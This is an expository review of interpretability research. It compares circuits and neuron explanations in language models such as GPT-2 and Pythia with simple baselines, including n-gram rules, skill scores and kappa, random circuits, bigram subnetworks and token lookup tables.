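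Another possible explanation is that the discovery data contained too few errors. GPT-2 small made only 135 errors on the 13,000 IOI prompts used for discovery. But Gemma was wrong on 38.4% of the discovery examples from ARC's challenge set, and a circuit with 1% of its connections still matched 80.3% of its correct answers but only 54.4% of its errors.

These circuits often match the model's errors poorly, but the method does not always produce this result. For example, on the Python documentation task under mean ablation, the EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers.

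### Attempts to recover the errors

Zhang and colleagues tried several repairs on IOI. Giving errors half the total weight in an ACDC search raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. Searching on 500 errors and 500 correct answers had a similar effect, with 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on correct answers.

The researchers also took the replacement values for ablation from prompts that the model gets wrong, using either averages or single prompts. Both versions increased error agreement. However, adding a constant to the repeated name's logit, which biases every answer towards the wrong name, reproduced at least as many errors and lost about as many correct answers. The increases are therefore not evidence that the circuit had gained the right computation. The comparison slightly favours the constant, because the researchers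 tuned it on the correct answers in the evaluation set.

The same criticism doesn't apply to their most successful repair, which restored 63 attention-head components that the original circuit leaves out. This raised error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1%, far more than adding a constant did. The enlarged circuit also did better under resampling, where error agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%. Under mean ablation, it lost 0.41 percentage points in correct answers on the main test set and 0.85 points on a further 5,200 prompts. The second loss exceeded the researchers' limit of half a point.

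They then examined the 137 errors that the enlarged circuit newly reproduced. In the original circuit, they replaced only the signal that the S-inhibition heads read from the second "John" and send to the heads that copy names. With the enlarged circuit's version of that signal, the original circuit made 120 of the 137 errors. The signal depends partly on the object that changes hands. When they replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with information from a prompt about "a snack", 107 of the 137 answers became correct. When they held the S-inhibition outputs fixed during the swap, 68 of those corrections disappeared.

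A separate route runs through five heads in the first layer, which alter how the model represents the correct name. Later heads then retrieve that name less successfully. Transferring this change alone reproduced 35 of the errors.

The object's influence fits with Moghadasi and Ghaderi's finding that GPT-2 small often failed on prompts about "the keys" when it could continue them freely. It also suggests a better simple predictor: fit a small table of objects that tend to make the model choose the repeated name, and use the one-line rule for all the others. This would test the enlarged circuit more strictly than a single constant, because it could predict which prompts the model gets wrong.

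### A skill score for the circuit

Overall agreement needs a reference point, since almost any sensible account of IOI gets a high score. A skill score supplies one:

skill = (circuit's agreement − baseline's agreement) / (1 − baseline's agreement).

Weather forecasters use scores of this form to compare a forecast with a simple reference, such as past averages. A circuit that always matches the model gets 1, one that only equals the baseline gets 0, and one that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score, with no lower limit.

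Zhang and colleagues don't calculate a skill score, but their results contain the necessary figures. Their main test of the enlarged circuit used 26,000 IOI prompts under mean ablation. GPT-2 small answered 25,775 correctly and 225 incorrectly. The one-line rule therefore agrees with the model on 25,775 / 26,000 = 99.13% of prompts. The 26-head circuit matched 99.34% of the correct answers, or about 25,605, and 14.22% of the errors, or 32. Its overall agreement is therefore 25,637 / 26,000 = 98.60%, and

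skill = (0.9860 − 0.9913) / (1 − 0.9913) ≈ −0.61.

The same calculation for the other accounts gives the following results. The last column, kappa, is a different measure of shared errors, explained below.

| Account | Correct answers matched (of 25,775) | Errors matched (of 225) | Agreement | Skill | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line rule | 25,775 | 0 | 99.13% | 0 | 0 |
| 26 heads | 25,605 | 32 | 98.60% | −0.61 | 0.14 |
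| 26 heads plus a constant | 25,499 | 46 | 98.25% | −1.02 | 0.16 |
| 26 heads plus 63 components | 25,499 | 169 | 98.72% | −0.48 | 0.50 |

The rule always gives the correct name, so it can't match the model on prompts where the model gives a wrong one. Its error agreement is therefore exactly zero, and would be for any model. Its overall agreement still reaches 99.13% because the model rarely makes errors.

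This also explains the negative skill scores. When the baseline always gives the correct answer, the formula simplifies to

skill = (errors matched − correct answers missed) / all errors.

The 26-head circuit matches 32 errors but misses 170 correct answers, a net loss of 138 out of 225. The enlarged circuit matches 169 errors and misses 276 correct answers. It predicts the model's errors far better than the rule does, but it agrees with the model less often overall because the model gives over a hundred correct answers for every error.

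Skill depends heavily on the baseline and the ablation. The 26-head circuit would score about 0.97 against a baseline that always picks the first name and so agrees about half the time. With resampling ablation, the circuit's score against the one-line rule falls to about −9.4. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) uses the same type of ratio to score the simple baseline instead, measuring how much of a deep-learning method's advantage over a trivial predictor the baseline recovers. If always picking the first name is the trivial predictor and the circuit replaces the deep-learning method, the one-line rule recovers about 101% of the circuit's advantage.

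Some circuits beat the rule. Zhang and colleagues also used optimal ablation, which replaces each missing component with a constant fitted to bring the circuit's outputs close to the model's. Their EAP-IG circuit for the Python documentation task then matched 89.9% of the model's correct answers and 60.0% of its errors. Overall, it agreed with the model 79.3% of the time, compared with 64.6% for a rule that always names the right argument, which gives it a skill score of 0.42. On IOI, the EAP-IG circuit scores roughly 0.2 with optimal ablation, though rounding in the published percentages alone could shift that by 0.1. Unlike the fitted constants, the rule doesn't use the model's outputs.

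Kappa sets a different reference point. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used it to compare the mistakes of people and image-recognition networks. Two systems that are usually right will agree often even if their errors are unrelated. If their accuracies are p and q, the expected agreement on whether an answer is right or wrong is

expected = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

and kappa is (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). A kappa of 0 means that the errors coincide no more often than chance would produce.

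The enlarged circuit's kappa of 0.50 is well above the original's 0.14, although both circuits have negative skill. These results are compatible because skill shows which account better predicts the model's next answer, while kappa shows whether a circuit's errors tend to fall on the same prompts as the model's. For tasks with more than two possible answers, this form of kappa also counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so error agreement is a stricter measure.

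Geirhos and colleagues point out that shared errors are necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. In their example, the sorting algorithms Quicksort and Mergesort always return the same list but arrange it by different steps.

### When faithfulness selects the worse circuit

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose which circuit to publish. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group as the error study, tests whether this leads them to the right one. It ranks the two circuits in each equal-sized pair by faithfulness on 100 prompts, measured by KL divergence from the model's output distribution, and again by behaviour on 100 other prompts. For most tasks, behaviour means agreement with the model's answers under resampling. A pair is misranked if the more faithful circuit scores worse on behaviour.

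The circuits came from four search methods, each run 30 times per task. The tasks were IOI, the Python documentation task, acronym completion, and Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small completes a phrase such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Greater-Than is an exception to the scoring because any later year counts as a success, whether or not the full model would choose it.

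With resampling in both rankings, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. EAP-IG had the highest rate and Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep, had the lowest. Most of the losses were small. In misranked pairs, the circuit that faithfulness ranked higher was on average 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points worse. Some reversals are expected because a tiny change in probability can flip a close decision, while a larger change elsewhere can leave the answer the same.

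Faithfulness misranked more pairs under other forms of ablation. When Geng and colleagues calculated it by replacing activations with zeros, it misranked 37.6% to 44.1% of the same pairs. For Edge-SP, the average loss in those pairs was 11.75 points. They also built circuits without a search method, by swapping random components in and out of published ones. On Greater-Than, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs of these circuits, compared with 4.4% for resampling.

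Their explanation is that ablation changes the inputs to the remaining components. A circuit may score well because it tolerates those altered inputs, even if it reproduces the model's behaviour less well. To test this, they selected 100 persistently misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the model's original signals outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking on both the search prompts and new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of missing connections was enough. The search tried up to 50 sets per pair, so the result shows that altered inputs can cause a misranking, but not that a researcher would know in advance which signals to restore.

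If a researcher selects a circuit by faithfulness and then compares it with a simple predictor on agreement, they may already have discarded a circuit with higher agreement. It is fairer to select the circuit by agreement on validation prompts, as one would select an n-gram model.

### Random circuits of equal size

A circuit should also do better than an arbitrary part of the network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this into a statistical test. They built 100 random circuits by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until each circuit had the required number of connections. The null hypothesis was that the proposed circuit beats fewer than 90% of such random circuits on faithfulness. Rejecting this at the usual 5% significance level requires the proposed circuit to beat at least 96 of the 100.

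The published circuits for IOI and Greater-Than passed easily, as they were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the whole model. The circuits for the Python documentation task and for continuing a repeated sequence were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of their models.

The four circuits did worse on stricter tests. None passed the equivalence test, which checks whether the circuit and the full model each get the higher task score about half the time. Some circuits were also larger than necessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

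They also tested removing the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. Removing any of the four circuits did more harm than removing an equally large random set of connections from outside it. But for IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the circuit had a larger effect than ablating the whole model when the replacement values came from similar prompts. This odd result did not occur when the replacement values were zeros, so the damage from removing a circuit is hard to interpret without trying more than one kind of ablation.

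Random circuits usually score poorly, but their score isn't always zero. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), circuits that process whether something is alive beat random ones by 85.6 to 93.5 percentage points of faithfulness in four models. But *Query Circuits* (2025) reports scores of around 0.1 to 0.2 for random circuits on two sets of multiple-choice questions. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.2 on those questions might be no better than a random one, so each task needs its own random baseline.

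The random circuits also need to be the same size as the proposed circuit as researchers actually run it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of running a circuit. One keeps only the selected connections, and the other keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. The second way increased apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because it adds many connections that the search rejected.

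Random circuits are a much weaker baseline than a good simple predictor. Outperforming them shows that the choice of components matters, but not that one needs to know the components to predict the output. The IOI circuit outperforms random circuits but does worse than the one-line rule.

### Whether a circuit is specific to its task

A circuit can also beat random circuits because it contains parts that the model needs for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, they selected the 10% of components with the highest importance scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of its examples. They then ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on every task:

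specificity gap = accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs, the gap was only 0.7 percentage points when EAP-IG supplied the importance scores and 5.4 points when RelP did. This suggests that ablating the circuit for addition, for example, would hurt a different task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. Yet on most tasks, ablating these circuits did more harm than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs, so they passed the random test.

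The circuits shared many components. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. The remaining components generally weren't task-specific either. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components that belonged to one circuit and not to another, the damage was usually about as large on other tasks as on the circuit's own task. Addition was the exception, with a 95% loss of accuracy on addition and 25% on the others.

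Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they varied greatly between examples of the same task. With EAP-IG, the neurons in the task's circuit made up a median of 3.9% of the neurons selected for a single example, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLPs. The IOI neuron circuit was not specific to its task, since ablating it left accuracy on IOI unchanged.

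These results show that comparing a circuit with random components is not enough to establish the circuit's function. Ablating circuits found for other tasks is a stronger control, and requires no new method if those circuits are already available. The results are not direct evidence against the 26-head IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, because that circuit contains no MLPs, which account for most of the overlap in Llama, and Wang and colleagues tested the functions of its heads individually.

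## How well simple statistics already predict trained models

IOI is an easy case for a simple predictor because one rule covers nearly every prompt. No such rule exists for ordinary text, where any word in the vocabulary could come next, but an n-gram model still matches a small language model's top choice about half the time. Some published figures are much higher, but they come from predictors that researchers chose after seeing the model's answer or from models that had barely begun training.

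### N-gram rules for the next token

Nguyen trained transformers on Wikipedia and on TinyStories, a large set of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. He built his 378 rules from token counts in the same training text. A rule can use up to seven of the most recent tokens, and it keeps each one, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. For example, after "the tired dog", one rule uses the words that followed that phrase in the training text. Another drops "tired" and uses the words that followed "the dog". A third replaces "tired" with a wildcard, so it also counts the words that followed "the brown dog" and "the furry dog".

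For each token in the test text, Nguyen selected the rule whose prediction was closest to the model's own output. He measured closeness by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no tokens in common. If the model gives "Mary", "the" and "John" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a rule gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the distance is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2.

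The table shows how often each kind of rule's top token matched the model's. The backoff rule is Nguyen's version, which omits the 0.4 factor and uses up to seven tokens of context.

| Rule | Uses the model's output | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backoff | No | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Closest of 8 rules that differ only in context length | Yes | 65.6% | 52.8% |
| Closest of all 378 rules | Yes | 78.0% | 65.0% |

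The paper's headline figures are slightly higher, at 79% for TinyStories and 68% for Wikipedia. They are based on a different measure of closeness, the largest difference in probability on any single token.

The eight rules in the middle row use the last seven tokens, the last six, and so on down to none. Backoff chooses among the same eight rules without seeing the model's answer. The middle row scores about nine points higher only because its context length is chosen after seeing that answer. Rules that skip tokens or use wildcards add another 12 points. A fair baseline can't use the model's answer, so its expected scores are those of backoff, about 57% on very simple text and 44% on Wikipedia. Longer contexts add little on Wikipedia, where backoff already reaches 42.9% with three tokens.

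The higher figures are still informative. Nguyen points out that a large enough set of rules could match every top choice trivially, for example by having one rule for each word in the vocabulary that puts all its probability on that word. But such rules would be far from the model's distribution whenever several words are plausible under the model. The rules he selected were fairly close, with an average distance of 0.274 on TinyStories, compared with 0.466 for backoff. So some n-gram statistic often resembles the model's whole distribution, but nobody can yet tell from the input which one it will be. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) also notes that how this selection works is unexplained. An account that predicted the selection from the input alone could gain up to 21 points over backoff on TinyStories, although part of that gain may be luck that no account could reproduce.

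Nguyen compared the predictions of five separately trained copies of his model on about 6,000 seven-token contexts from TinyStories. When the copies gave similar predictions, a rule using one of the eight context lengths usually came close to them, even if the context was rare in the training text. When the copies disagreed, no single rule could match them all. Researchers can therefore use agreement between training runs to find the inputs where a simple predictor is most likely to succeed.

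Within the range Nguyen tested, model size made little difference to how well the rules matched. On Wikipedia, the closest of the 378 rules matched 63.8% of the top choices of a model with 160 million parameters and 65.0% for one with 1.4 billion, although the larger model was better at predicting the text itself. These models are small by present standards. Nguyen doesn't expect rules about literal tokens to account for everything the best models do, such as writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics on request.

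### Where the 98% comes from

Michaelov and colleagues measured how well three simple predictors account for the probabilities that models give to words. They tested 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and some were not transformers. For each checkpoint, the researchers took the log-probability of one word in each of about 78,000 sentences and fitted a linear regression:

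log P(word) ≈ a + b₁ × log frequency + b₂ × log 5-gram probability + b₃ × similarity.

Frequency is the word's share of a large body of text. The 5-gram probability is the word's probability given the four preceding words, with backoff to shorter contexts. Similarity is how close the word's vector is to the average vector of the preceding words, and it is high when their meanings are related. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the log-probabilities that the regression explains.

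R² peaked when word frequency had its strongest effect, reaching between 0.86 and 0.98 depending on the model, and then fell sharply. At the peak, a model has learned which words are common but makes little use of context, so a predictor based mostly on word frequency is bound to do well.

In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) found that the largest models they studied, from the Pythia series, correlate most strongly with bigram and trigram probabilities very early in training. The correlation peaks at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. The peak for word frequency comes even earlier. Afterwards, the regression's weight on frequency falls and its weight on 5-gram probability rises, until both level off.

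Late in training, the three predictors still explained at least half of the variance for the largest models, but their fit had dropped more than for small models, so the 98% figure doesn't describe a finished large model. By this stage, the largest models were also beginning to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the largest models' predictions had come to depend on more complex cues.

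Bigrams alone show the same effect of size. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) compares bigram probabilities with those of fully trained models on English web text, and reports correlations between their surprisals (negative log-probabilities). Squaring a correlation gives the R² of a regression that predicts the model's surprisal from bigram surprisal alone.

| Finished model | Correlation with bigrams | R² |
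|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.737 | 0.54 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.48 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.650 | 0.42 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.40 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.624 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.582 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 0.34 |

Both sets of R² values concern the probability of the word that actually came next in the text, which may not be the model's top choice, so they aren't comparable with Nguyen's agreement figures. A predictor can get a fairly high R² just by separating common words from rare ones, even if its top prediction is wrong most of the time.

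A simple predictor could also achieve an R² above 0.5. Michaelov and colleagues mention longer n-grams and better measures of similarity as possible improvements. Some predictable variance probably remains, because their own small models correlate with each other at 0.93 or higher, which corresponds to an R² of at least 0.86. If large finished models are similarly consistent from run to run, much of the variance that the three predictors miss is systematic.

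The regression results held up well on new sentences and barely changed when the word counts came from text the models had not trained on. The fit is therefore evidence that the models follow general statistics of English, but not that they copied the counts of a particular training set.

Models trained on other kinds of text also rely on short contexts at first. The predictions of Nguyen's TinyStories model moved closer to those of rules with up to four tokens of context and later moved away, but kept getting closer to those of rules with six or seven. For transformers that learn an artificial grammar, *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) calculates the loss of a predictor that uses only the two preceding symbols, and identifies that loss with an initial stage of training. A baseline's score therefore depends on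 when in training it is measured, and a score from an early checkpoint is weak evidence about the finished model.

### Counting within the prompt

The n-gram models described so far count sequences only in a large body of text. But a language model can also pick up a pattern that occurs only in its prompt, such as a made-up first name that is repeatedly followed by the same surname. A simple predictor can do this too if it counts sequences in the prompt.

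Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, tested how closely such counts match a transformer. They generated artificial languages from random machines with up to 12 hidden states. Each state allows one to four possible symbols. The machine picks one of these with equal probability, and that symbol determines the next state. Each prompt contains 10 to 20 strings from one machine, and the transformer predicts each next symbol. The test languages did not appear in training, so the transformer had to learn each one from its prompt.

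An ideal predictor would work out the hidden machine. The Baum–Welch algorithm, a standard method for this kind of problem, tries to do this. A 3-gram model just counts which symbols followed earlier occurrences of the last two. The researchers also trained a small neural network that learns to combine three sets of frequencies from the prompt into a prediction: those of all symbols, of the symbols that followed the current one, and of the symbols that followed the last two. The network receives no other input. The table gives the average total variation distance between each predictor and a 12-layer transformer.

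| Predictor | Distance from the transformer |
|---|---|
| Reweighted n-gram model (the small network) | 0.16 |
| 3-gram model | 0.21 |
| Baum–Welch | 0.31 |
| True probabilities of the language | 0.36 |

The transformer's predictions are thus closer to n-gram counts than to the language it was supposed to learn. The reweighted model comes closest because it was trained on the same prompts as the transformer, though never on the transformer's outputs. Depth also matters, since a two-layer transformer was closer to a 2-gram model (0.20) than to the 3-gram model (0.25).

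The comparison covers only the first 100 symbols of each test prompt, when there is still little evidence about the language, so any predictor would be some distance from the true probabilities. The reweighted model is only partly a simple predictor, because its inputs are easy to interpret but the network that combines them is not.

#### Induction heads as n-gram counters

These results fit what Akyürek and colleagues found in the attention patterns of an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 attend to the previous symbol, so together they can give each position information about the two symbols before it. The head in layer 5 then attends to the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current pair. If the prompt ends in "n h", it attends to the symbol after each earlier "n h".

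This is a longer-context version of an induction head, the type of head that detects repetition in the IOI circuit. A basic induction head attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token and raises their probability. Suppose the current token is "a", and earlier in the prompt "a" was followed twice by "b" and once by "c". If the head attends equally to those three tokens and copies them to the output, it gives "b" a probability of 2/3 and "c" 1/3, the same as a bigram model that counts within the prompt. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) defines the general case, in which a head matches the last k tokens and the output equals the frequencies of the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of that sequence. The n-gram formula describes what such a head computes, while the circuit locates that computation in the model.

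Attention patterns alone do not establish that the head computes these frequencies, so Akyürek and colleagues trained probes on the activations. The probes recovered bigram and trigram frequencies more accurately from transformers than from other kinds of network. But they also detected more accurately from transformers whether two positions shared the same hidden state. Transformers may therefore track the machine to some extent, although the head in layer 5 showed no preference for positions in the same state.

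The researchers also built fixed n-gram heads into several kinds of network. In models with 340 million parameters, this reduced perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token) on natural text by up to 6.7%. Counting n-grams within the prompt evidently helps with natural language too, but the improvement is not evidence that an ordinary model already relies on such heads.

Strict counting has a weakness, because the last few tokens may have occurred together only once before, or never. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, proved that a two-layer transformer without MLPs can avoid this by also using partial matches. It compares the last k tokens with the k tokens before every earlier position and gives each earlier position a weight that grows exponentially with the number of matches. In the simplest case, with all k places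 counting equally, the prediction is

P(token) = Σ exp(β × matches) over earlier positions holding that token / Σ exp(β × matches) over all earlier positions.

β sets how much more weight the head gives to better matches. In an invented example with k = 2, β = 2 and two possible tokens, A and B, the earlier positions might divide up as follows.

| Preceding tokens that match | Weight of each position | Positions holding A | Positions holding B |
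|---|---|---|---|
| Both | exp(4) = 54.6 | 1 | 0 |
| One | exp(2) = 7.4 | 1 | 4 |
| Neither | exp(0) = 1 | 5 | 5 |

A strict 3-gram count uses only the one full match, so it gives A a probability of 1. The weighted version gives A 54.6 + 7.4 + 5 = 67.0 out of a total of 101.5, or a probability of 0.66. Raising β to 5 increases this to 0.97, and the weighted version approaches the strict count as β grows.

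The transformer can also attend to a special token that many models include at the start of the text. This adds the same amount to every possible next token, much as if each had occurred a few more times. If the start token gets as much weight as one full match, the probability of A in the example falls from 0.66 to 0.60. Both methods have counterparts in older n-gram models. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing mixes estimates from several context lengths, and additive smoothing adds a constant to every count.

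D'Angelo and colleagues tested the theory on transformers they trained on sequences from random Markov chains, in which the next token depends only on the last k tokens. The transformers used partial matches when there was no start token. When there was one, they added constants to the counts, and they combined both methods when shorter contexts carried useful information about longer ones. In these settings, the transformers matched or outperformed standard count-based predictors.

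This may help explain why the reweighted model in Akyürek's experiment, which could also mix context lengths, was closer to the transformer than the plain 3-gram model was. If a circuit's predictions beat strict n-gram counts, the next baseline to try is the smoothed formula, which has only a few adjustable numbers and doesn't require access to the model. Like the counts, the formula works on repeated random text, where an n-gram model fitted to a training corpus is useless.

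Most of this evidence comes from small models and artificial sequences. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) reviews related work in the same setting, including a study in which models first guessed uniformly, then predicted from single-token frequencies, and later from bigrams. It also notes that evidence linking induction heads to learning from the prompt is causal in small attention-only transformers but correlational in larger models.

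### The weights that carry bigram predictions

Some networks also contain an identifiable subset of weights that reproduces bigram statistics from the training text. To find this subset, called a bigram subnetwork, Chang and Bergen froze a trained model and attached a switch to each weight in its layers. They then trained the switches to make the network reproduce bigram probabilities with as few of these weights as possible, setting the rest to zero.

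In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of those in the layers, had a correlation of 0.959 with bigram surprisal, compared with 0.632 for the full model. In models of all sizes, the correlation levelled off at around 10 million weights, with the largest share of those weights in the first layer's MLP. The 0.17% excludes the embeddings, which convert tokens into lists of numbers at the input and lists into token scores at the output. The search kept all the embeddings, which make up most of the roughly 200 million weights outside the layers in Pythia 1B.

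Removing the bigram subnetwork from the full model greatly increased its loss, about as much as removing a slightly larger subnetwork that Chang and Bergen had trained to preserve the model's own predictions. The model then just repeated a single common token. Removing the same number of random weights, distributed the same way across layers, had almost no effect.

The bigram table describes nearly exactly what the isolated subnetwork computes. It is less clear that the full model uses the subnetwork's weights to make bigram predictions, because the search is powerful enough to find such predictions in places where training did not put them. Chang and Bergen repeated the search on a version of Pythia 1B with trained embeddings but random weights everywhere else. With no penalty on size, the best subnetwork reached a correlation of 0.986, compared with 0.987 in the trained model. Even a single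 linear transformation between the trained embeddings reached 0.936. Much of the bigram information is therefore in the embeddings, and a high correlation is weak evidence about the layers.

The ablation results are stronger evidence, because they concern the trained model and include a random control. They show that these weights matter for producing sensible text of any kind, but not that the model first makes a bigram prediction and then improves on it. Chang and Bergen don't claim that it does, though their measurements are compatible with the idea. In the full models, the first layer sharply shifts the activations away from the current token's representation and towards the one used to predict the next token, and the bigram subnetworks reproduce this shift.

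The subnetworks also persist after the full model has become less like a bigram model. In Pythia 1B, they matched the bigram model best around step 4,000, more than two thousand steps after the full model most resembled it. By the end of training, a subnetwork of 500,000 weights could still reach a correlation of about 0.92, down from 0.95. A simple statistic may therefore still have a role inside the network even as its correlation with the model's outputs falls.

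Chang and Bergen propose using the bigram subnetwork as a starting point for testing other circuits. Normalised faithfulness is usually scaled so that an empty circuit scores zero, which means a circuit can raise its score just by getting the model to produce plausible words. Adding the circuit to a bigram subnetwork instead would show what it contributes beyond bigrams.

### Grammar tests that a 5-gram model can pass

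Simple statistics can also do well on tests of grammatical knowledge. These tests often pair a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one that differs in one respect, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. BLiMP, a widely used test, has 67 types of sentence pair, and Zorro, a version with simpler vocabulary, has 23.

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) compared BabyBERTa, a small transformer, with two 5-gram models trained on the same transcripts of speech to young children. One 5-gram model used words and the other used part-of-speech labels. A rule-based program labelled the transcripts, and a conditional random field trained on its output labelled the test sentences. Each 5-gram model beat BabyBERTa on 8 of the 23 test types in the Zorro grammar benchmark.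 At least one of the two beat it on 11 of the 23, and on about a third of the test types in BLiMP, another grammar benchmark.

The 5-gram models succeed because choosing the correct sentence in many of the pairs doesn't require sentence structure. Four of BLiMP's six types of subject–verb agreement put the verb directly after its subject, so a bigram model is enough to choose between "dogs bark" and "dogs barks". Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote one simple rule for each type of pair, and these rules averaged 94.0% on Zorro and 84.4% on BLiMP. For one Zorro type, the rule is just that the third-last word should be "the". The researchers tailored the rules to the tests, so the scores don't show how BabyBERTa chooses its answers, only that a high score is possible without any knowledge of grammar.

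The 5-gram models fail when another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys near the cabinet are". Here the nearest noun is singular, so short word sequences favour "is". A 5-gram model trained on 3.1 billion words of news did only slightly worse than neural networks when the subject and verb were adjacent, but it scored far below chance when a noun separated them. The neural networks lost up to 20.5 percentage points on these sentences, but they had learned some pattern that spans the intervening noun. That pattern could still be simple, since making the verb agree with the first noun gives the right answer in all of these sentences.

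Equal scores are also weaker evidence than agreement. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues came closer to measuring agreement by comparing average scores for 512 sentence types, using a more varied set of sentences from a linguistics journal and a textbook. The BabyBERTa models' scores correlated very highly with a trigram model's log-probabilities, and much less with human judgements of how acceptable the sentences were.

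## Lookup tables as rivals to explanations of neurons and features

N-gram models are rivals to explanations of a whole network's outputs. Researchers also explain much smaller parts, for example by saying that a neuron responds to days of the week. Such an explanation should predict the neuron's activation at each token in a text, and the obvious simple rival is a lookup table with one number for each token in the vocabulary.

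These neurons are inside the MLPs, and their activations are the intermediate numbers an MLP uses to calculate its output. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 neurons in total.

### Scoring an explanation by simulation

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write short explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons. For each neuron, the OpenAI researchers searched 50,000 pieces of text for the 20 that activated it most, and gave GPT-4 these texts and the neuron's activations on them. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then received only the explanation and some other text, and predicted the neuron's activation at every token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 if the two rise and fall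 in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

Most neurons are inactive most of the time, so random text may contain hardly any activity to predict. The researchers therefore also scored explanations on a mix of random excerpts and excerpts that strongly activate the neuron. Scores were often low even on this mix. In their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) give an average of 0.147 for layer 10. They add that scores generally fall with depth and are much lower for larger models. The OpenAI team raised the layer-10 average to 0.718 by searching for combinations of neurons that were easier to explain. But the search maximised the score, so it may simply have favoured patterns that are easy for a simulator to predict.

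Correlation is a cheap substitute for a causal test called ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions and measures how much the model's output changes:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean).

D is the average divergence between the original and altered output distributions. D(mean) is the divergence from fixing the neuron's activation at its overall average. A score of 1 means the predictions can replace the neuron's real activations without changing the output, and 0 means they do no better than that average. This test takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

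Neither score measures what the neuron is for. In an example from OpenAI's summary of the study, a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. The summary also warns that a high-scoring explanation could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text because it describes only a correlation.

### The token table as a baseline

The OpenAI team compared GPT-4's explanations with a table of each neuron's average activation for each token. They also gave GPT-4 the tokens with the highest averages and scored the explanations it wrote from them. If the table scores higher than these explanations, some information was lost in putting it into words. If GPT-4's ordinary explanations score higher than the ones based on the table, the surrounding text in the excerpts it was shown probably helped.

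The table is a hard baseline to beat partly because it is so large. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so tables for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would hold about 15 billion numbers, ten times the model's parameter count. A one-sentence explanation that scores slightly lower may still be more useful to a reader. But there is no evidence that it captures more than a list of tokens unless it correctly predicts something that the table gets wrong.

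The table's failures were also useful. Dan Mossing, one of the researchers, found many of the less trivial neurons by comparing neurons with token baselines, including some that respond to similes. A simile depends on how words such as "like" are used, so an average for each word can't identify it. The team also found a neuron that responds to breaks in a pattern, and others that depend on context.

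A token table can be incomplete even in the first layer, where information from other positions has had little time to arrive. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small that respond to context, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English in the surrounding text.

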